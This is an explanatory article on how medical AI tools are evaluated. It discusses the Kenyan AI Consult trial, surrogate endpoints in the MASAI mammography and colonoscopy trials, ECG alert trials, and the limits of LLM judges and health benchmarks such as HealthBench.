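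Whether patients received better care is less certain. The interface let officers copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Measures of what officers did showed no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group received the right treatment, including no antibiotic where none was needed, compared with 46% in the other group. New diagnoses of high blood pressure were no more common with the tool (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.67 to 1.08). Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they cannot rule out a moderate improvement. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

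Agweyu and colleagues cite a quality-improvement study of 40,000 encounters at the same clinics, which found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors with an almost identical tool. They argue that better care of this kind may eventually lead to better outcomes, but the trial provides no evidence of that.

### What the trial rules out

The abstract states that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure within 14 days". More exactly, the trial did not detect a reduction. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that the usual significance test can provide evidence against the idea that a treatment has no effect, but never evidence for that idea. So the confidence interval is the result to look at.

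For the Kenyan trial, the interval for the adjusted difference runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The team concludes that large benefits are unlikely and small ones remain possible. But they designed the trial to detect ten fewer failures per 1,000, which is inside that interval, so the trial has not quite ruled out a benefit of that size. The interval for the odds ratio, which comes from a different statistical model, gives a slightly different answer because it stops at 0.55, just short of a halving.

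The raw counts, however, show 1.5 more failures per 1,000 with the tool, with an interval from about six fewer to nine more after widening for a design effect of 1.5. These figures rule out a halving of failures but not a substantial increase, so how far the trial reassures us about harm depends on whether we accept the adjustment.

A benefit too small for this trial to detect could still be worthwhile. If AI Consult prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, running the model costs about eight dollars per failure prevented. The team notes that the full system costs more.

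The trial's results also could not include benefits that take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his heart rate led Njeri to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, he would have gone home. If nobody had noticed the defect in the next two weeks, that visit would have counted as a success in the trial.

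### Showing that a tool is no worse

An AI tool that saves time or money can be useful without improving outcomes, so a non-inferiority trial may be enough. The trial succeeds if the confidence interval for the difference in outcomes excludes any worsening beyond the margin, which is the largest worsening the investigators decided in advance to accept.

Showing that a tool is no worse can take as many patients as showing that it is better. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* uses the example of a trial comparing short and long treatment for a type of pneumonia. If both treatments work in 60% of patients and the non-inferiority margin is ten percentage points, the trial needs about 800 patients. A margin that wide would be useless for treatment failure in Kenya, where a tool that raised the rate from 2% to 12% would only just fail the test. With a margin of five per 1,000 and no true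 difference between the groups, a trial would need about 12,300 patients per group before any allowance for clustering.

Dilution is more dangerous here than in an ordinary trial. If clinicians ignore the tool, both groups receive the same care and have similar outcomes, so a harmful tool can pass. In the pneumonia example, only 75% of patients received their assigned treatment.

The upper end of the adjusted interval in Kenya, one extra failure per 1,000, would meet quite a strict margin. But the team had not set a margin in advance, and choosing one after seeing the results would make the test meaningless. They also warn that finding no difference in rare harms does not show that the two groups were equally safe.

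### Deaths and hospital admissions

Serious events were too rare to show whether the tool affected them. Death or hospital admission occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the true effect could be anything from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. Independent reviewers found no serious event that the tool had caused, which is some reassurance, but reviewers can recognise harmful advice more easily than they can notice that a patient would have done better without the tool.

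Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations by two outside academics showing that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these events. Bilal Mateen, the senior investigator, told Michigan Public it would take about 139,000. The formula gives a similar result of about 60,000 patients per group, or 120,000 in all, to detect a 25% relative reduction from the comparison group's rate of 0.37%. A design effect of 1.5 would raise the total to 180,000, about 19 times as many patients as the team enrolled in three months.

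The team decided not to extend the trial because of cost and logistics. By the time a trial of that size finished, clinics would probably be using a newer model. Agweyu and colleagues regard the choice of primary endpoint for a general-purpose primary care assistant as an open question, since no single disease captures what the tool does and the outcomes that matter most are usually too rare to measure reliably.

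## Can an earlier measurement stand in for the outcome?

Few research teams can enrol more than 100,000 patients, so most trials of medical AI use a surrogate endpoint that occurs sooner or in more people. For example, suppose researchers want to know whether software that marks growths on the screen during a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera) prevents bowel cancer. If the software cut the ten-year risk of cancer from 1% to 0.8%, they would need about 35,000 patients per group by the usual formula for trial size, and would have to follow them for ten years. They could instead count the patients in whom doctors find an adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer. If the software raised that share from 36.7% to 44.7%, they would need about 590 patients per group and would have each result within days.

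The small trial answers the original question only if finding more adenomas leads to fewer cancers.

### What makes a surrogate valid?

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and the treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate. The last condition is the hardest to meet. It means that once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing whether the patient had the treatment tells us nothing more about their risk:

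P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Suppose 10% of people with high blood pressure have a stroke, compared with 2% of people without it, and a drug cuts the share with high blood pressure from 40% to 20%. If the drug works only by lowering blood pressure, strokes fall from 52 to 36 per 1,000 people. If it also causes 20 strokes per 1,000 in some other way, the total is 56, which is worse than without the drug. Yet blood pressure has improved just as much, and people with high blood pressure still have more strokes than people without it.

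Checking Prentice's conditions requires the outcome data that researchers hoped to avoid collecting. A single trial also rarely has enough events to show that the surrogate accounts for the whole effect. Statisticians therefore compare many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, plotting each trial's effect on the outcome against its effect on the surrogate. If trials with larger effects on the surrogate consistently have larger effects on the outcome, researchers can use a new trial's surrogate result to predict its effect on patients. They usually summarize the relationship with R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain, which ranges from 0 (no prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction).

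Even a high R² supports using a surrogate only for the kind of treatment tested in those trials. A relationship that holds for blood pressure drugs may not hold for software that changes who receives them. Very few trials of medical AI have measured both a surrogate and a patient outcome, so nobody can yet draw a useful graph of the relationship.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and raised deaths

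After a heart attack, people who have frequent premature beats from the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable that they would save lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, and in 1,727 of them (75%) a drug suppressed the beats. They then randomly assigned those patients to an active drug or a placebo, so the comparison included only people in whom a drug had already worked, as judged by the surrogate, suppression of the beats.

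After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, and a relative risk of 2.5 (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

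The abnormal beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected survival in some way that the beats did not reflect. If the investigators had counted only beats, they would have reported success in three out of four patients. An AI tool that reads scans can cause harm indirectly, because its findings lead to biopsies, operations and drugs, which can do harm that a count of findings leaves out.

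### Mammography: the MASAI trial

In breast screening, the number of interval cancers is a surrogate closer to what matters to patients. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Radiologists overlooked some of them, and others grew quickly after the screening. Counting them also provides a check on negative screens, and six of the 13 mammography studies reviewed by Sossavi, Roy and Molière had no such check.

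The largest test is the Swedish MASAI trial, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

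The team wanted to save radiologists' time without missing more cancers, so it designed a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 20%. The AI would count as non-inferior if the confidence interval for the ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it stayed below 1.20.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
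| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The totals for interval cancers and for cancers found at screening are calculated from the published rates, so they could be off by one or two. For example, the 82 interval cancers are the 19.5% that screening did not find, so it found about 338.

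The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was just below the threshold of 1.20, so the AI passed.

### Where "12% fewer" comes from

A ratio of 0.88 is a 12% reduction, but the difference is 11 women out of almost 106,000, and the confidence interval includes both a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. The p-value was 0.41, so if the AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. AusDoc's headline nevertheless presents the reduction as an established effect. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

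A trial with 80% power to show a 12% reduction from this starting rate would need about 590,000 women per group, 11 times as many as MASAI had.

Other coverage went further. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases" in interval cancers, but the decrease was not statistically significant. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* described the trial as the first to show that AI improves outcomes for patients with breast cancer. Passing a non-inferiority test shows only that reading with AI is unlikely to be much worse than reading without it. That is still useful because it means one radiologist with AI can read most mammograms in place of two, and Sweden, like many countries, screens a great many women.

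Gommers and colleagues also reported fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 versus 48) and fewer of the faster-growing types (43 versus 59). AusDoc reported these differences as reductions of 21% and 27%. The researchers presented the counts as descriptive, and with numbers this small, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 43 to 59 more than one time in ten.

### Cancers that would never have caused harm

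Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.031), without more false alarms. But the rise came mainly from more cancers found at screening (338 against 262), rather than fewer interval cancers afterwards.

If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have come to light within two years, the AI group should have had about 17 interval cancers, but it had 82. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the AI prevented about 37 interval cancers, about half the number of extra cancers found. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have appeared later, so those women were treated earlier and may have benefited. Others might never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding such disease is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes people to surgery, drugs and worry without benefit.

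An overdiagnosed cancer raises measured sensitivity. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but by the end of follow-up doctors had found about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard-reading group. In the extreme case where all 65 additional cancers were overdiagnosed, removing them would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 77% and shrink the gain over standard reading from 6.7 points to about 3. The true gain is probably between those two figures. The next screening rounds will help to narrow it down, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the other if the AI mostly found cancers early, and about as many if it mostly found harmless ones.

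Survival after diagnosis can't show whether screening saves lives, although people often quote it, because it can increase without anyone living longer. If doctors find a woman's cancer at 63 and she dies of it at 66, she survives for three years after diagnosis. If screening finds the same cancer at 60 and she still dies at 66, she survives for six years after diagnosis without living any longer. Overdiagnosis inflates survival further by adding patients who would never have died of the disease. Researchers therefore compare deaths among everyone in each group, including women who were never diagnosed.

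### Colonoscopy: more adenomas, but how many fewer cancers?

Colonoscopy has more randomised trials behind its surrogate than any other part of medical AI. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises a 2024 analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues that pooled 44 of these trials, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* gives further results.

| Measure | Standard colonoscopy | With AI |
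|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one polyp found | 47.9% | 56.1% |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Patients with advanced neoplasia found | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Adenomas missed | 35.3% | 16.1% |

A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining. Advanced neoplasia means cancer, or an adenoma whose size or appearance under the microscope makes cancer more likely. The last row comes from trials in which each patient had a second colonoscopy right after the first, to find any growths the first had missed.

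Doctors using AI found an adenoma in eight more of every 100 patients, but advanced neoplasia in only about one more. Most of the extra adenomas are therefore the kind least likely to become cancer. Researchers also disagree about whether AI helps find sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss and can turn into cancer. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 trials with 38,986 patients and found that two commercial systems, ENDO-AID and GI Genius, may detect more of them. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes another analysis of 48 trials, which found no statistically significant improvement in detecting these lesions or advanced adenomas with any system.

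The gain is also less dependable outside the early trials. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* compared 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, where experienced doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with AI and 37.7% without. The trial was too small to rule out the average gain of eight points. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) randomised 1,356 people at hospitals in Taiwan where doctors already found many adenomas. Overall, detection with AI was non-inferior to detection without it. It rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup of people with a positive stool test, and the additional adenomas were tiny. These still led to more frequent colonoscopies, because American guidelines recommend that patients with more adenomas return sooner.

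The main evidence for adenoma detection as a surrogate is that patients of doctors who find more adenomas later develop fewer bowel cancers. But those doctors may also look more slowly, insist on a cleaner bowel and remove growths more completely, and software that draws a box around a polyp does none of these things. Nobody has shown how many cancers the software prevents. Current guidance recommends neither for nor against its routine use because certainty about the outcomes that matter to patients is very low.

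### Trials that counted deaths

A few trials have measured the outcome directly instead of using a surrogate. The Taiwanese electrocardiogram trial, published in 2024, tested for a reduction in deaths as its primary endpoint. The cardiologist Eric Topol noted in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published before it had done so.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that trial, in which doctors received a warning when the AI classified a patient as being at high risk of dying. The published death rates correspond to roughly 290 deaths with the alerts and 340 without. By a rough calculation, four more deaths in the alert group would have made the difference statistically insignificant.

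Nearly all the benefit was among the roughly one in ten patients whom the AI rated as high risk. Their hazard ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.90), and Topol puts the difference at seven deaths per 100 patients. We would expect this pattern if the alerts worked, because doctors received no warning about the other patients. The high-risk patients also received more intensive care than their counterparts in the comparison group.

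It is less clear how the alerts saved lives. Among high-risk patients, deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, or from about 19 deaths to two. That accounts for less than a third of the overall difference of seven deaths per 100 patients, so most of the difference was in deaths from other causes. The AI's score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis in the comparison group, so it may measure how ill a patient is overall rather than the state of the heart. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully worked out the mechanism. Thirteen of them may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the algorithm, which is another reason to want a trial by a different team.

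A later trial from the same medical centre shows why a better surrogate may leave deaths unchanged. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 13,631 randomised inpatients. The AI was used to detect a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors made about 100 new diagnoses with the AI and 75 without it (hazard ratio 1.50, interval 1.11 to 2.03). Doctors with the AI did not do more heart scans, but they chose better whom to scan. Among the high-risk patients they scanned, 34.2% had the condition, compared with 20.2% without the AI.

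Within 30 days, about 294 patients had died in the AI group and 306 in the other group, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17). About 25 extra diagnoses could hardly have changed the roughly 300 deaths in each group, and drugs for a weak heart take longer than a month to show their full effect. The result is therefore not evidence for or against using new diagnoses as a surrogate.

The Chinese stroke trial that dominated the pooled result for major cardiovascular events measured both quality of care and patient outcomes. Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, randomised 77 hospitals. According to the American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024), hospitals with the system gave better care by the trial's quality measures, and their patients had significantly fewer vascular events, such as new strokes, within three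 months. Staff knew which group their hospital was in, and the intervention had several parts, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the AI. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinicians' notes improved but treatment failures did not detectably fall. Two trials with different tools, diseases and quality measures are far too few to show when better scores on quality measures lead to better health.

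### Joining a tool's accuracy to older trials

Where no trial has followed patients to the outcome, researchers can estimate the benefit by combining separate studies, an approach called linked evidence. They take the number of additional patients the tool identifies from one study and multiply it by how much treatment helped patients with that condition in older trials.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a decision model based on an American trial of AI screening. Such a model simulates patients' diagnosis, treatment and later illness, using probabilities for each step from whichever studies supply them. Tsai and colleagues note that doctors in the trial diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients with the AI and 1.6% without it, a difference of five per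 1,000.

The table shows how those five diagnoses affect deaths, using invented treatment figures. In both columns, four of the five patients take a drug that cuts their risk of death by a fifth. The columns differ only in the patients' risk before treatment.

| | Extra patients resemble those in older trials | Extra patients are less ill |
|---|---|---|
| Extra patients treated, per 1,000 screened | 4 | 4 |
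| Five-year risk of death without the drug | 30% | 10% |
| Five-year risk of death with the drug | 24% | 8% |
| Deaths prevented per 1,000 screened | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| People screened to prevent one death | 4,200 | 12,500 |

The benefit is three times as large in the first column, although the tool's accuracy and the drug's relative effect are the same in both columns. Side effects do not shrink along with the benefit. If the drug seriously harms 2% of those who take it, it prevents three deaths for each person it seriously harms in the first column, but only one in the second.

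The less favourable column is often the more realistic one, because doctors usually find the sickest patients without help. In Tsai and colleagues' trial, the extra diagnoses were mainly of moderately reduced ejection fraction, and the AI did not significantly change the number of severe cases diagnosed. Many heart failure trials enrolled patients with moderately reduced ejection fraction, so the older evidence may still apply. But most of those patients had symptoms, while patients flagged by an alert during a hospital stay for something else may have none. The older evidence fits the tiny adenomas in the colonoscopy trials even less well, and the same may be true of some of the 76 extra cancers in MASAI.

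A model will also overestimate the tool's value if it counts the drug's whole benefit for a patient whom doctors would have diagnosed a year later anyway, because the tool has given that patient only one extra year of treatment.

Linked evidence is more trustworthy when a tool finds the same patients as the old method but sooner, or with fewer false alarms. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* lists a trial of 43,234 patients in which an AI read electrocardiograms for signs of a heart attack caused by a blocked artery. In the emergency department, the median time from arrival to reopening the artery was 82 minutes with the AI's alerts and 96 minutes without. Most of these patients would have had the same diagnosis and procedure anyway, so older evidence on the harm of delay applies to them quite directly. The number of lives saved by treating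 patients 14 minutes sooner remains uncertain.

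## Can expert judgement or simulated cases stand in for patients?

Measuring a surrogate endpoint still requires patients. Many studies of medical AI use no patients and instead ask experts to judge a tool's output or test the tool on simulated cases. These studies are quick, cheap and easy to repeat, and they provide much of the evidence on medical language models.

### Marking an open-ended answer

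A language model's paragraphs have no single correct version to compare them with, so someone has to read each one. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues note in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) that one company's software drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week, far more than clinicians could review.

The usual solution is a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Clinicians write it, and then clinicians or a second language model, called the judge, mark every answer against it. For example, a rubric for a consultation note might give five points for recording a new drug, three for recording that the patient should return if they feel dizzy, and two for not repeating old information. A note that meets only the first and last criteria would score 70%.

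In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics for 823 cases, most of them excerpts from real consultations. The rubrics were for scoring notes by Hyperscribe, software that turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's record. For each case, a clinician picked the best and worst of several notes and then wrote a rubric. The team accepted the rubric only if a judge, marking each note three times, always gave the best note a higher score than the worst. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Among those the team used, the median gap between the best and worst notes was 83 points out of 100, partly because the team had discarded the rubrics that failed to separate them.

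The team also had a language model write rubrics, which cost about two cents each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. They ranked ten notes per case by each rubric and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, two clinicians' rubrics agreed better with each other (median tau 0.47 to 0.57) than a clinician's did with the model's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, the clinicians' agreement with each other fell to between 0.38 and 0.43, and their agreement with the model was 0.42 to 0.46.

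Even the better figures show only modest agreement. With ten notes, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put about 32 of the 45 possible pairs in the same order and 13 in opposite orders. The model caught up partly because the clinicians agreed less with each other once nearly all the notes were good. The same judge applied every rubric, so the comparison tests who should write the criteria, not whether the marks are right. The rubrics cover only how faithfully a note records the consultation. Hyperscribe's maker, Canvas Medical, funded the work.

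### Do the judges agree with physicians?

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from clinicians and AI models in seven studies, and had GPT-5, Claude and Gemini score the same answers with the same rubrics. On three of five tasks, the best of the three models agreed with physicians at least as often as physicians agreed with each other, but the best model was not the same on all three. On the most detailed rubric, which has 19 points, Gemini matched physicians on 68% of answers, while GPT-5 and Claude matched them on 30% or fewer. The average scores the three models gave on that task ranged from 57% to 74%, so a study's result could depend heavily on which model does the scoring.

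The team also trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, on between 2 and 46 physician-scored cases per task. Its agreement with physicians matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three of the five tasks. On the 19-point rubric, its agreement was 61%, against 67% between physicians. Using PrecepTron instead of physicians to score cases, the team reproduced the main findings of five published studies. This method is useful for comparing a new model with an old one on the same terms. It does not confirm the original findings, because PrecepTron learned to mark as those physicians did, including any leniency.

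High agreement can also hide serious failures. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of 100 notes, five of which clinicians consider unsafe. A judge that passes every note agrees with the clinicians on 95, as does a judge that catches all five unsafe notes but wrongly flags five safe ones. Kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, can help detect some of these failures. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), two physicians rated an AI's plans for diagnostic tests and agreed on 86%, but kappa was only 0.28 because they approved nearly every plan.

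Abou Mrad and colleagues collect evidence that real judges have such blind spots:

- Across eight judge designs, judges could tell a complete note from the same note with one fact removed little better than chance.
- In a study of a tool for paediatric care, judges asked for a pass or fail verdict passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.
- In an audit of three commercial note-writing tools, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

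Other research has found that AI judges favour longer answers and answers from their own family of models, though Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 did not validate the judges with human experts, and the rest used a median of three experts.

### Agreement is not accuracy

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and uses GPT-4.1 to mark models' replies against clinicians' criteria. OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a judge and concluded that it had reached "clinician-level agreement". Kaul and Khurshid reanalysed the 5,105 test items on which two clinicians and GPT-4.1 had each judged whether a reply was factually accurate.

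| | Both clinicians: accurate | Clinicians disagreed | Both clinicians: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1: accurate** | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| **GPT-4.1: inaccurate** | 221 | 208 | 205 |

GPT-4.1's raw agreement with a given clinician was 78.5%, and the two clinicians' raw agreement with each other was 75.4%. But nobody checked the replies against anything except opinion, so these rates can't show whether GPT-4.1 or the clinicians were more accurate. All three agreed on 3,380 items, or 66.2%. Suppose they were right on all of those. If GPT-4.1 was wrong on all the other items, its accuracy was 66.2% and the clinicians' was about 88%. If it was right on all of them, its accuracy was 100% and the clinicians' was 78.5%.

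The 66.2% is calculated by assuming that the three were right whenever they agreed, so it is not a true minimum. A less extreme assumption is that two clinicians who agree are right, whether or not GPT-4.1 agrees with them. GPT-4.1's accuracy would then be between 66% and 91%, depending on who was right about the 1,258 items on which the clinicians disagreed.

The table also shows that GPT-4.1 was more lenient than the clinicians. It approved 88% of the replies, while they approved 79%, and it approved 246 of the 451 replies that both clinicians considered inaccurate. When one clinician found a reply inaccurate, the other agreed 42% of the time and GPT-4.1 29%. GPT-4.1's overall agreement with the clinicians was still higher than their agreement with each other because they considered most replies accurate.

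The questions would still be unrepresentative even if the answers were marked perfectly. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, used a language model to classify 18,707 consumer questions from six benchmarks, including HealthBench. They found that 5.5% were about managing a chronic disease, but chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to American doctors' offices. Only 73 involved suicidal thoughts, and just nine of those were in the newer benchmarks built around conversations and data from wearable devices.

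### Drug labels and guidelines as the truth

Some benchmarks take their correct answers from official documents instead of clinicians. Kaul and Khurshid tested this approach with the published case of a 28-year-old woman who had been admitted to hospital nine times in a year with pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. She had one altered copy of the cystic fibrosis gene but had not been diagnosed with the disease. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the pancreatitis resolved.

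Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question about whether ivacaftor would help, with "effective, with low certainty" as the correct answer. They ran it through the automated checks behind RxQA, a benchmark whose developers had a language model compare each answer with the drug's official label. The checks accepted "ineffective" as correct because the model relied on the label. Labels cover only approved uses, but in some fields 30% to 80% of drug use is off-label. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the model the published case, it chose the right answer. It also correctly answered "ineffective" for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol.

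The example is weaker evidence about the drug because nobody knows whether the woman would have recovered without it. Pharmacists also reviewed RxQA's questions and might have caught the mistake, but a similar benchmark, TreatmentPC, had no pharmacist review.

Clinical guidelines can mislead in a different way, because they rarely cover patients with complicated histories. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman taking a heart drug that made her ankles swell and a second drug to treat the swelling. Her doctor stopped the first, cut the dose of the second, and treated both problems successfully. OpenEvidence, an AI service that cites guidelines, recommended raising the dose of the second drug.

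Asking clinicians to write the criteria does not avoid this problem. In HealthBench Professional, a benchmark based on medical professionals' questions, Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a guideline or similar document. In studies of everyday practice, doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Some of these departures are poor care, but others may be good judgement that the benchmark would mark as wrong.

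Kaul and Khurshid started from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models to see how often researchers use real patient outcomes. Of these, 789 nominally concerned treatment, and 702 of those relied on guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable benchmarks that tested treatment decisions against real patients' outcomes.

They propose training models on long-term patient records and testing whether the models can predict the results of randomised trials. They consider several objections:

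- **Privacy.** They reply that medical AI already trains on sensitive records, and that researchers can learn treatment effects from groups without exposing individuals.
- **Poor data.** They concede that most medical databases are not ready for large-scale training, and recommend a gradual shift.
- **Flawed trials.** Trials can be small, lose patients or exclude typical ones. Kaul and Khurshid reply that a model can learn how a trial's design affects its result.
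- **Conformity.** Any usable tool must follow guidelines and clinical consensus. They answer that AI should help to improve that consensus, not just repeat it.
- **Neglect of diagnosis.** Focusing on treatment might devalue the tasks AI does best. They reply that medicine's own shift towards patient outcomes did not harm laboratory research.

The reply on flawed trials is the least convincing, since a model trained on biased trials also needs enough unbiased ones to detect the bias. Developers would also have to keep the published results of the test trials out of the training data, or the model could repeat them instead of predicting them. Accurate predictions of trial results would show that the model has learned about treatments, but not that patients do better when their doctors use it.

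### Fewer errors according to physicians

The first large study of AI Consult, the assistant in the Kenyan clinics, relied on physicians' judgement. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health gave the tool to a randomly chosen half, approximately, of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits over 11 weeks. The error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 of those visits, and the main results use only sampled visits from after the first month.

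A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, read the notes and rated four aspects of care from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. GPT-4.1 later rated the notes with the same instructions.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, rated by physicians (95% interval) | Reduction, rated by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 46.5% |
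| Tests and investigations | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 9.9% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 19.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 21.5% |

The random allocation and blinded raters make this much stronger evidence than a test on written questions, because it shows that real clinicians wrote better notes with the tool. It is harder to tell whether their patients received better care. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and a physician reading a note cannot know whether a missing examination was never done or just not recorded. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only slightly better than chance on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement would usually make a real difference between the groups look smaller, but it also shows that the raters only loosely agreed on what counts as an error.

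Judging from the published figures, physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of the group without the tool and 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up questions. Most of the errors the physicians found evidently did not stop patients from feeling better within about a week.

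Patients' reports are also an imperfect guide to good care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines from clinicians were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% vs 12.3%), perhaps because they had been given the medicine they wanted.

These results are compatible with the later randomised trial, which had about 4,700 patients per group and did not detect a fall in treatment failures. If failures fell in proportion to treatment errors, by 12.7% from a rate of 2%, a trial would need about 45,000 patients per group to detect the fall, before allowing for clustering. If most errors are harmless, failures could fall by much less than errors, or not at all.

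### Simulated patients

Researchers know the diagnosis in a simulated case and can test an AI on it without risk to anyone. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays five doctors. One proposes diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for flaws in the others' reasoning, one watches costs and one checks the work.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the method in an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI reads two or three sentences about the patient, then can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the whole case file but releases only what the doctor or AI asks for. If they order a test that the published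 case does not include, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because the reply "not available" would hint that they were on the wrong track. Another model marks the final diagnosis.

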